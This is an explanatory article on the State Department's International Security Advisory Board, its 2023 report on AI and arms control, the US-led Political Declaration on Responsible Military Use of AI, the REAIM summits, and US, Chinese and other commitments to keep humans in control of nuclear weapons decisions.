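# The State Department's International Security Advisory Board and US Diplomacy on Military AI

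## What is the International Security Advisory Board, and how did it come to advise on AI?

The International Security Advisory Board (ISAB) is a panel of experts that advises the US Secretary of State on arms control, disarmament, nonproliferation and related security questions. Most of its members have been academics, former officials and staff of research institutes. They met a few times a year, mostly in private, and wrote reports on subjects the State Department gave them. On 31 October 2023 the board approved the *Report on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Verification*. In it, the board endorsed the Department's voluntary declaration on military AI, backed its refusal to adopt the phrase "human control" for autonomous weapons, and advised that the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain with people. US diplomats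 took positions on the same questions before and after the report. How much the board's advice influenced those positions depends partly on what kind of body it is.

### The board and its legal footing

The board traces back to a 1961 law that let the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then separate from the State Department, set up advisory boards. Congress moved that agency's work into the Department in 1998 and rewrote the clause. The clause is now in the section of the U.S. Code headed *General authority of Secretary of State*, and it authorizes but does not require the Secretary to establish one "scientific and policy advisory board" on arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament. The board was once called the Arms Control and Nonproliferation Advisory Board, according to SourceWatch's wiki entry *International Security Advisory Board*.

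The board's sponsor is the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, the Department's third-tier official for weapons matters. Under an older charter, in use around 2012, the Under Secretary appointed up to 30 members for two-year terms, could remove them at will, and chose both the chair and the executive director who ran the board's business. The board reported to the Secretary through the Under Secretary, and members needed a Top Secret clearance. The Department budgeted no more than $287,000 a year and two and a half staff positions for the board, and expected it to meet about once a quarter.

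ISAB comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law now codified in the U.S. Code under *Government Organization and Employees* (2024). Under the Act, only the President or a federal officer may decide what the government will do, or what policy it will express, on a matter that a committee has studied. The Secretary can therefore adopt ISAB's recommendations, ignore them or do the opposite. When a committee that advises the President submits a public report, the President or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what the government proposes to do about it, or why it will do nothing. The Act places no such duty on department heads, so it did not require the Secretary to publish a reply to the 2023 report.

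The Act also gives the host department control over meetings. A federal official must attend each one and approve its agenda beforehand, and may end the meeting if they judge that the public interest requires it. Meetings are open to the public unless the department finds a legal ground for closing them, and for ISAB the usual ground is classified material. The State Department's *International Security Advisory Board (ISAB) Meeting Notice; Closed Meeting* (2024) gives that reason for closing the session on 25 June 2024. The public can still ask to inspect the board's unclassified papers.

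AI became part of the board's remit fairly late. The State Department's *Renewal of International Security Advisory Board Charter* (2017) listed arms control, disarmament, nonproliferation, international security and related public diplomacy. Its *Renewal of International Security Advisory Board* (2019) added cybersecurity and the national security aspects of emerging technologies. The first Trump administration made that change three years before anyone asked the board for a report on AI. The next renewal on record, which the department announced on 2 June 2023, also listed outer space and critical infrastructure.

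### Norms, declarations, treaties and autonomous weapons

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. States write some norms into law and leave others as practice. A practice can become binding as customary international law if states follow it widely and do so because they believe the law requires it.

A political declaration sets out what governments intend to do without creating legal duties. A government can join by announcing it, and may lose trust if it later breaks its word. One example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which US officials drafted and launched in February 2023. A treaty legally binds the states that join it. New START, for example, was a treaty that capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia until February 2026. Diplomats in the UN talks on autonomous weapons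 often speak of a "legally binding instrument", which can mean either a new treaty or a protocol added to an existing one. For the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense also needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, which is one practical reason why administrations of both parties like declarations.

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. One example is a munition that circles over an area until its sensors pick up a radar signal, then dives at the source. A remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous in this sense if a person watches the video, picks the target and fires. The definition doesn't require machine learning, and some weapons that fit it are decades old. Most military uses of AI don't involve firing weapons, such as sorting intelligence, planning supplies or predicting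 when an engine will fail. The Political Declaration covers military AI in general, while the UN talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons.

### How the 2023 report came about

Bonnie Jenkins, the Under Secretary under President Biden, asked for the AI study on 18 October 2022 and wanted it by April 2023. Her terms of reference included questions about norms for military AI and about AI in nuclear operations, alongside the board's more traditional subjects. The board was new. ExecutiveGov's *Bonnie Jenkins Announces Members of International Security Advisory Board*, from the same month, lists 22 members and gives their first subject as the security effects of climate change and scarce resources. AI was soon added. Middlebury College, whose institute employs the nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis, announced that, as a member, he would take part in studies on artificial intelligence, climate change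 and nuclear deterrence.

A study group of eight members under Shirley Ann Jackson, a physicist who had led Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, drafted the text. The older charter barred subcommittees from sending their work directly to the Department, and this draft also went to the full board. The members present approved it unanimously on 31 October 2023, six months after Jenkins's deadline, and the Department released it on 16 November.

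The study group was still working when the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomy in weapons in January 2023 and when the State Department launched the Political Declaration that February. When members voted to adopt the report in October, they were assessing policies that the government had already announced. The report therefore can't have produced the declaration, though officials may have heard the group's views informally before the vote.

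Military norms were also only part of the board's work. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster*, a news account from the time of release, describes a 68-page assessment and mostly covers other subjects, including the detection of secret nuclear weapons programs. The board thought AI could help spot such programs earlier by searching large amounts of data for small signs that a civilian program was turning military. It advised the Department to build this into its nonproliferation work together with the intelligence agencies.

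The board was more worried about biology and chemistry. It judged AI "likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development", though it called the size and timing of the risk uncertain, and it found no agreement inside the US government about how to deal with it. It recommended closer ties with biotechnology companies and a common understanding with allies. The board also pointed to gaps in the export controls meant to keep advanced AI out of hostile hands. For example, a foreign user who can't buy restricted chips may still be able to rent computing power through the cloud.

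Edwin Dorn, the board's chair, wrote in his covering letter that the Department and its partners would need "fundamental changes" to cope with these technologies. But on the three questions of current diplomacy that the board addressed (the declaration, autonomous weapons and nuclear use), it mostly advised the Department to continue its existing approach.

### How independent was the advice?

According to a disclaimer in the report, its views are the board's own and not official policy of the State Department or the US government. This is literally true, and the Department could publish the report without committing itself to anything in it. But the board was less separate from the government than the disclaimer suggests.

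Several members were serving officials, which the older charter expressly allowed. ExecutiveGov's list includes Heather Hurlburt, chief of staff to the US Trade Representative, and Ian Simon, an adviser at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The most relevant to AI was Michael Horowitz, a political scientist known for his work on military technology and one of the eight study group members who drafted the board's advice. According to ExecutiveGov, he headed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in October 2022, the month Jenkins commissioned the study. That office handled the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which the board's advice concerned, and led the work on the directive of January 2023. The directive contains the American standard that people must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

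The group also consulted Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on the same policy and later co-wrote a commentary on the Political Declaration. This was sensible, since anyone studying US policy on autonomous weapons would want to hear from the people who wrote it. Horowitz probably knew more about the subject than anyone else on the board, and nothing suggests that either man broke a rule. But if the board had reached the Pentagon's position without the Pentagon's help, its agreement would be decent evidence that the position persuades informed outsiders. Because Horowitz was in the drafting group, the agreement is much weaker evidence of that.

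But the 2022 list also names people from organizations that regularly press the government for more disarmament: Jon Wolfsthal of Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons; Paul Walker of the Arms Control Association; and Edward Levine of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They are unlikely to have signed whatever officials gave them. However, the unanimous vote included only the members present, and they voted on the report as a whole. A member who cared mainly about biological weapons or nuclear verification could have voted yes without thinking hard about the wording on autonomous weapons.

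The board's technical expertise is also a concern. By law, a majority of its members must have distinguished themselves in physics, chemistry, mathematics, biology or engineering. Job titles are a poor guide to training, but most of those on the 2022 list suggest backgrounds in political science, diplomacy or policy work, and none is in computer science or machine learning. This matters less for questions about norms than it would for technical questions such as the reliability of target recognition. The board's views on what states should promise each other deserve the weight given to experienced security specialists, but they aren't technical findings about what the systems can do.

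### What became of the board after January 2025

The board's last meeting with a known public notice was on 30 October 2024, a week before the presidential election. According to the State Department's *International Security Advisory Board (ISAB) Meeting Notice* (2024), the members were working on biotechnology and military-civil fusion (China's policy of pooling civilian and military technology), multilateral disarmament bodies, and arms transfers. The agenda did not include a separate study of AI.

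The board needed a new charter by about the middle of 2025, because the renewal that the State Department (2023) published in June 2023 was good for two years from filing. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a committee set up by an official ends automatically after two years unless an official renews it first. No renewal notice has come to light, nor has a termination notice, an announcement of dismissals or a list of new members. Since the Department published renewals in 2017, 2019 and 2023, the lack of one in 2025 suggests that the charter probably lapsed and the board ceased to exist in law, but its formal status remains unconfirmed.

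The website of the Leadership Council for Women in National Security (LCWINS) lists Hurlburt's years on the advisory board as 2022–2025, which is consistent with either a dismissal early in 2025 or an expired charter. The site still lists another member, retired ambassador Laura Kennedy, as a current member, but her entry is undated and may be old.

It would not have been unusual for ISAB to end quietly. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*, an analysis of federal records from late 2025, counted about 160 advisory committees that the administration had eliminated that year, and found others that had stopped meeting or had no members left. Many closed with little or no public announcement. The Pentagon acted more openly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of all its advisory bodies in a memo of 23 April 2025. *Defense Policy Board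 renewed* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that by August the Pentagon was re-establishing its main policy board, with room for up to 20 members. There is no sign of a similar effort to re-establish ISAB.

The offices that the board used to advise have changed as well. In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganized the Under Secretary's part of the Department. Thomas DiNanno (2026), the new Under Secretary, described the changes in his Senate testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*. He said that a single Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation had replaced two bureaus that were often at odds, and that the tasks of a new Bureau of Emerging Threats include countering malicious uses of AI by adversaries. He didn't mention ISAB when he listed the bureaus and offices under him, but this is weak evidence about the board's status,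 since a panel of part-time advisers is not an office. On AI, he spoke of penalizing adversaries who misuse it, making American AI security the international standard, and building an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

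## How has the United States promoted voluntary rules for military AI?

US officials launched the Political Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. At first, the declaration was a US text that no other government had endorsed. The State Department revised it during 2023 and began announcing endorsers that November.

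### What the declaration covers

The revised text contains ten measures, which apply to everything a military does with AI. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in their line-by-line commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, that "military AI capabilities" include weapons but also payroll, recruiting and the software that helps commanders make decisions. Shawn Steene, the Pentagon official whom the board's study group consulted, helped develop the declaration, while Chris Jenks, an Army adviser on the law of war, was not involved in developing it.

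Most of the measures concern how a military should acquire and manage the technology. Armed forces should adopt the principles and take steps, such as legal reviews, to make sure they use AI in line with international law. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with high-consequence applications. Each system should have a clearly defined use, and the military should test it for that use throughout its service life. If a system keeps learning after delivery, the military should check that its safety features still work. The people who operate a system or approve its use need enough training to know its limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The remaining measures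 deal with unintended bias, appropriate care by personnel, and documentation that auditors can follow.

Paul Dean, a senior arms control official, defended the measure on defined uses in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). He worried that countries would buy an AI application and use it for something its makers had not designed it for, which could lead to mistakes and misinterpretation.

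The declaration's wording leaves governments a lot of discretion. The word "appropriate" qualifies the legal steps, the care that personnel take, the testing and the safeguards. Endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and each government decides what information is appropriate. Steene and Jenks note that the audit measure does not require a state to allow inspections by anyone outside its own defense establishment. The measure on senior oversight covers development and deployment but not use. The declaration does not ban any weapon, set a minimum standard for testing or provide a way to check whether states comply.

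### What changed between February and November 2023

The February version had twelve statements, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. Most of the later changes came from negotiating individual words with other governments, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024).

A few changes made the text stronger. The February text asked for a system's methods and data to be auditable, and the November text asked for them to be transparent to the relevant defense personnel as well. The warning about automation bias was new, as was a line asking states to consider how AI could help protect civilians. The November text also changed "deliberate" steps against unintended bias to "proactive" ones. Steene and Jenks quote "deliberate" from the Pentagon's AI principles and "proactive" from NATO's,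 so the change was probably a small concession to allies who had already agreed on NATO's wording.

Other changes weakened the declaration. Under the February version, states were to design their systems so that people could disengage or deactivate them. The November version listed this ability as one example of an appropriate safeguard. It also no longer called for senior officials to oversee "all" high-consequence systems, and it dropped a line about applying the practices to exports of military AI. A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons was removed as well because, according to Depp, many signatories did not want to appear to legitimize those weapons.

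The revision also removed the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the February text had used in its statement about the care that personnel should take. The November text calls only for "appropriate care", although its measure on training still refers to "context-informed judgments". Neither Depp nor Steene and Jenks explain the cut. Governments that prefer "human control" may not have wanted to endorse the American alternative, but this is a guess.

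The revision also kept the promise to continue discussing implementation, which Depp thought had been dropped, but moved it to a list of commitments at the end. The November text was a little less demanding about how states should build their systems, and dozens of governments were willing to endorse it. Their support was probably worth the looser requirements, since a voluntary declaration has little value if only its drafter supports it.

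### The board's advice and the dates

The board advised the State Department to pursue agreement on the declaration "aggressively" and to recruit countries with regional influence, such as Singapore, Brazil and Chile. It also wanted officials to choose a venue for the roll-out and plan how states would implement the measures. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and decide by consensus. If treaty talks left the CCW for another forum, the board wanted the United States to offer the declaration as the base text.

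Much of this advice was out of date within a day. On 1 November 2023, the day after the board's vote and more than eight months after the launch, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsers in a speech in London and called on other states to join. Accounts differ on whether there were 31 or 32 endorsers. Diplomats must already have revised the text, recruited this first group and chosen the occasion before the board voted. By 13 November, when the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 partners, officials had also announced a meeting of endorsers for early 2024. The board had been due to report in April, so the drafters may have written this part when the questions were still open.

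The advice on whom to recruit is easier to test. Singapore was among the 45 partners, but no Latin American country was, including Brazil and Chile. The Dominican Republic joined later, but in March 2024 Depp still counted Latin America among the regions where the United States needed to win over more governments. There is no known announcement that Brazil or Chile joined the declaration.

Brazil and Chile had reasons to hesitate. In 2018 they had joined Austria in proposing negotiations on a legally binding instrument for autonomous weapons, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. But Austria endorsed the declaration, so supporting a treaty did not rule out joining. The board was right that Brazil and Chile would have been valuable recruits, because their support would have shown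 that the declaration appealed to countries that wanted stricter rules.

Using the declaration as a base text was a contingency plan. It made sense to have a draft ready, since whoever supplies the first one usually has an advantage in a negotiation. But the declaration would have been an odd starting point for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Many treaty supporters want to prohibit some of these weapons, which the declaration doesn't do, and its measures also cover software unrelated to weapons, such as payroll systems.

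The board probably influenced the campaign only after November 2023, if at all. The group of endorsing states, counting the United States, grew from 46 that month to 51 in January 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024), and to 54 by late March. Dean still gave the figure as 54 in May, after leading a delegation to Singapore and Vietnam. He said the endorsers came from every UN regional group and that the United States had set out to build a diverse coalition. The board recommended this kind of outreach, but officials had been doing it before the board reported.

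### From endorsement to working groups

The endorsers met near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 161 participants from 60 countries. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), 46 of the 54 endorsing governments sent delegates and 14 other countries attended as observers.

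The meeting divided the work among three groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which dealt with defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, including training and documentation. Austria led the group on oversight, including legal reviews and the role of senior officials. The groups were to work for a year before a second plenary in 2025.

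The agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's experience. Delegates heard about the AI ethics principles it had adopted under President Trump in 2020, and the official who designed its online Responsible AI Toolkit explained the toolkit to them. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper" and that the aim was to build states' ability to meet its standards. Her State Department counterpart, Mallory Stewart, thought it was particularly valuable because governments could discuss their problems with each other in private. REAIM, by contrast, also included companies, academics and campaigners.

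The process stopped in 2025, after the change of administration, according to Just Security's February 2026 analysis, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. There is no sign that the second plenary took place or that the working groups published any results. The administration has not announced that it is withdrawing the US endorsement, so the United States may still formally support a declaration that it no longer promotes.

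### The three REAIM summits

The REAIM summits also produced voluntary documents. The United States endorsed those from The Hague and Seoul but not the one from A Coruña.

| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 at the summit, by one count | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
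| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague document only called for more discussion and invited states to develop national frameworks and principles. The organizers had not invited Russia. The *American Journal of International Law* note puts the number of endorsers at 57, while Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported more than 60.

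The Seoul document set out 20 actions but, as Just Security noted, gave little detail on how to carry them out. China declined to endorse it, mainly because of a passage on human involvement in nuclear decisions.

The organizers at A Coruña tried to be more practical. Under the document from REAIM (2026), states should assess risks before they deploy a system, keep audit trails, report incidents and consider naming an official responsible for AI in each relevant department. It also suggests visits between facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Much of the rest resembles the Political Declaration, including the provisions on legal reviews, rigorous testing, training and clear responsibility within the chain of command. A government that intended to follow the declaration would have found little to object to in the A Coruña document.

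But support fell. Waldersee's Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), said that 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed by the end of the summit. Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, counted 40. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) eventually listed 45, including Singapore and Chile but not Brazil. By 2026, then, Chile was willing to endorse voluntary rules on military AI, at least in a document that other governments had sponsored.

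The drop has several plausible explanations. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also said tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS thought states had lost momentum when the summit was delayed from 2025 to 2026. The text became more specific as the United States stepped back, so it is impossible to tell from the numbers which mattered more.

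### Why the United States stepped back

Neither Waldersee nor RSIS reported an official American explanation for A Coruña. The closest thing to one is a United Nations vote a few months earlier. The United States supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI from the Netherlands and South Korea in 2024, but in 2025 it opposed the follow-up, which arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva. The Assembly adopted the follow-up by 167 votes to 5, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The other countries voting against were Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

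In its explanation of the vote, the United States promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution could lead to a global regime with centralized control over AI and American forces. According to Just Security, US officials also argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

These objections fit A Coruña poorly, since its document was voluntary and came from outside the UN. But at the closing ceremony a senior Spanish diplomat urged that the summit's conclusions feed into UN debates, according to Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026). An administration that feared UN control could have seen the summit as a step towards it. Or officials may just not have wanted to commit to more rules of any kind. The Pentagon's AI strategy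 of January 2026 called for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and, in Just Security's reading, limited the constraints on AI to "any lawful use".

China's stated position was almost the reverse. It wanted the UN to play "its due role" and supported frameworks "based on broad consensus", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China had objected to the nuclear passage in the Seoul text, but that can't explain why it declined to join in 2026, because the A Coruña document left the passage out.

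### Do voluntary rules change anything?

The most obvious advantage of voluntary rules is that states can adopt them quickly. The declaration went from no announced endorsers at the end of October 2023 to 46 two weeks later, counting the United States. Government experts had been working on autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2017 and still had not agreed on a definition. But this comparison overstates the advantage, because the declaration avoided the hardest disputes, such as which weapons to prohibit.

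Voluntary rules are also flexible. Dean called the measures "meta rules" because states could apply them to many kinds of AI, including ones that did not exist yet. Governments can change them as they learn from testing. In CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the declaration could offer a practical path towards binding agreement and described its contents as common sense that everyone would accept.

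The measures may not change much, though, if everyone would accept them anyway. Depp, who supported the declaration, warned that talking only to governments that already agree amounts to writing down an existing norm. The best evidence against this worry would be a military that had changed its testing or training because its government had endorsed the declaration. At the 2024 plenary, officials described strong interest in the Pentagon's toolkit but gave Breaking Defense no such example. It was early to expect one, and the working groups that might have produced examples ended the following year.

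Voluntary practice also does not easily become binding law. The declaration's drafters stated that it created no legal duties, so a state that follows it has not shown the sense of legal obligation that customary law requires. The declaration could still help a later treaty by giving governments common terms and testing methods.

Campaigners for a treaty were much more hostile. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. The worry is reasonable, because a government under pressure to accept binding rules can point to its voluntary ones and say it has already acted. But Austria, which had long supported a treaty, endorsed the declaration and agreed to lead one of its working groups, so its diplomats evidently thought they could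 pursue both a treaty and voluntary rules.

The events of 2025 support a different criticism, that voluntary rules depend on whoever is in office. The declaration didn't oblige a new administration to hold the second plenary or to give notice before stopping the work. A treaty would have made leaving slower and more visible, though it wouldn't have guaranteed compliance. In the briefing where he promoted the declaration, Dean complained that Russia had stopped implementing the New START treaty.

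The declaration also depended unusually heavily on one government, which had drafted it, recruited for it and convened its meetings. REAIM had several hosts, and it continued when the United States stepped back. Most of the original coalition was still willing to endorse voluntary rules without the United States. Of the 45 governments that Washington named as partners in November 2023, 34 are on Spain's list for A Coruña. The missing 11 include Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, but why they stayed out is unclear. However, the A Coruña summit ended with no announcement of a fourth summit, and RSIS doubted that another outcome document would be much use.

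## What has the United States promised about human control of nuclear weapons?

The United States has promised that people will stay involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons and in carrying it out. The State Department cut a sentence repeating this promise from the Political Declaration in 2023, but the United States had already made the promise elsewhere. The Trump administration renewed a version of it in May 2026. The promise does not rule out using AI in nuclear operations, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, already uses AI to analyze data.

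### The 2022 commitment

The best-known version of the promise is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon's periodic public statement of nuclear policy. The Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The sentence doesn't mention AI. It comes at the end of a paragraph on preventing mistaken, accidental or unauthorized launches, so it applies to any kind of automation.

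Informing a decision means collecting and interpreting what the President needs to know. For example, satellites may detect the heat of a missile launch, and officers judge whether the signal is real before alerting the President. Executing a decision means carrying out the President's order, which includes confirming that the order is genuine and launching the weapon. The promise also covers ending nuclear use, so a machine could not decide alone when to stop firing.

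The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a 2012 Pentagon definition of "in the loop". A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage a specific target until an operator has selected and authorized it. A human "on the loop" can stop the system, but the system doesn't need approval to attack. The definition fits the promise about executing decisions better than the promise about informing them, since an early-warning system doesn't attack anything. The review doesn't explain what the human must do when the task is to interpret data, or which actions count as "critical".

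This promise allows many uses of AI. A program could search satellite images for missile launchers, combine reports from different sensors or draft options for the President, as long as a person takes part in each critical step. The promise rules out a system that detects an attack and retaliates by itself. It probably also rules out sending the President an attack warning that no person has reviewed, because reviewing the warning seems as critical as any other step.

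### How the wording changed

The United States made the promise jointly with France and the United Kingdom in July 2022, shortly before the review. Their paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022), describes it as "long-standing policy". They wrote the paper for a conference reviewing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognizes those three countries, China and Russia as nuclear-weapon states. They offered the promise as one of several measures that the conference might endorse. Later documents changed its wording, sometimes in important ways.

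| Document | What people must provide | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper for the NPT conference, July 2022 | "human control and involvement" | Informing and executing decisions |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" | Informing and executing decisions |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | "human control and involvement" | Informing and executing decisions |
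| Political Declaration, November 2023 | No nuclear sentence | – |
| REAIM document, Seoul, September 2024 | "human control and involvement" | Informing and executing decisions |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defense act for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions" | Executing decisions |
| REAIM document, A Coruña, February 2026 | No nuclear sentence | – |
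| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" | Informing and executing decisions |

The Political Declaration of February 2023 turned three nuclear powers' promise of human control over nuclear weapons into a rule for every state. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this rule a "cardinal proposal" of the declaration. But most of the governments that US diplomats hoped to recruit had no nuclear weapons, and the full November text, which Steene and Jenks reprint, doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

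Depp attributed the cut to the signatories' reluctance to legitimize nuclear weapons. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) give another explanation in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Citing remarks by Under Secretary Jenkins at the launch event that November, they report that talks with allies had suggested the subject needed "much more discussion". Both explanations could be true, because a diplomat might well describe an objection of principle as a need for more discussion.

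As Depp pointed out, cutting the sentence made little difference to US policy, since the Nuclear Posture Review still applied. But the United States lost the support of dozens of other governments for the same standard. It regained much of that support in Seoul ten months later, when more than 60 countries endorsed the sentence almost word for word. Su and colleagues count four nuclear-armed states among them: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the others had no nuclear weapons, so the objection that helped remove the sentence in 2023 can't have been universal.

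### What the board advised

In its AI report, the board reasoned that the worse the result of a wrong decision, the less often people should leave that decision to a machine. Because a mistaken nuclear launch is about as bad as a result can be, the board advised limiting the use of AI in nuclear command. It thought AI should gather and combine information while a human remained "the ultimate decision maker".

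The rule doesn't account for how often people make the wrong decision. In some tasks a machine might be so much more reliable that delegating would be safer even when the stakes are high. This matters less for nuclear war, because nobody can test a system against a record of real nuclear attacks, so it would be hard to check claims that the system is more reliable than a person. The board's conclusion seems right, but it was already US policy. If anything, the board's phrase is less demanding than the Nuclear Posture Review, which requires a human in the critical steps of gathering information as well as in the final decision.

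The board also wanted the United States to keep approaching China about AI safety, even if China was unlikely to agree. It argued that a Chinese or Russian refusal would make the American position look better. This made the offer seem almost free of risk, because the United States would benefit whether or not the other side agreed. But Chinese officials could see this too, and they may be less willing to discuss a proposal if they suspect it is meant to embarrass them.

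The International Security Advisory Board's *Report on Deterrence in a World of Nuclear Multipolarity* (2023) is about deterring Russia and China at once. A study group under Jon Wolfsthal drafted it, and the board approved it on the same day as the AI report. It has little on AI, but in it the board suggested that the five nuclear-weapon states might agree to a "human in the loop" statement at their regular meetings, known as the P5 process. Depp recommended the same forum a few months later.

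In this second report, the board thought talks on strategic stability had a better chance with China than with Russia. It listed the risks of emerging technologies and threats to nuclear command systems among the possible subjects. It also recommended seeking more "behavioral arms control", in which countries adopt safer practices for their nuclear forces without necessarily signing a treaty. One existing example it gave was an American "artificial intelligence initiative", presumably the Political Declaration.

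### What diplomacy achieved

American and Chinese officials met for arms control talks on 6 November 2023, six days after the board's vote, so the two governments had probably arranged them before the board gave its advice. Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo (2024), in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, that this was the first round in several years. The United States had proposed steps such as giving notice of missile tests. The Chinese asked questions but brought no proposals, and Stewart did not mention AI in her account.

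In May 2024 the United States publicly urged China and Russia to match the promise it had made with Britain and France on human control of nuclear weapons. That September, China refused to endorse the Seoul document. Fortune covered the refusal in *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), but the headline overstated the document, which did not ban anything.

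Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently. This was the first such statement China had made with the United States, and it is the most important result of this diplomacy.

The wording may partly explain why Xi accepted in Lima what his diplomats had turned down in Seoul. The Seoul text covered every critical action that informs or carries out a nuclear decision, while the Lima statement covered only the decision itself. China could therefore agree to the Lima statement without limiting how it uses AI in early warning. China may also have preferred to deal directly with the United States rather than endorse a text that US allies had promoted, though neither explanation is confirmed.

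The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* called the Lima statement an encouraging precedent but noted that it did not define how the commitment should work in practice. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply or enforce the principle. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, said that US diplomacy on the subject had stalled under the second Trump administration. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, but no known US–China agreement from 2025 or 2026 contradicts him. There is also no sign that either government has withdrawn the Lima statement.

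Other governments have also made promises. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take ultimate responsibility and keep "all relevant weapons systems" under their control. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. In March 2024 Depp listed India and Pakistan among the nuclear states that had made no statement on the subject. Pakistan endorsed the Seoul text that year, and India's foreign secretary promised human control over nuclear decisions in February 2026.

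China and Russia didn't quite give the outright refusal that the board had thought would be useful. They avoided the American wording and published looser versions, which makes it harder for the United States to present itself as the only responsible power. But this is better for the norm than a refusal, since governments face some consequences for breaking a public promise. Those consequences may be small, because outsiders can't inspect the software in another country's nuclear command system.

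### The US position in 2026

Congress adopted its own version in section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This is weaker than the 2022 promise in one respect, because it covers carrying out the President's decisions but not informing them. But changing the act takes new legislation, while the 2022 promise was made in a Pentagon review, which a later administration can replace without asking Congress.

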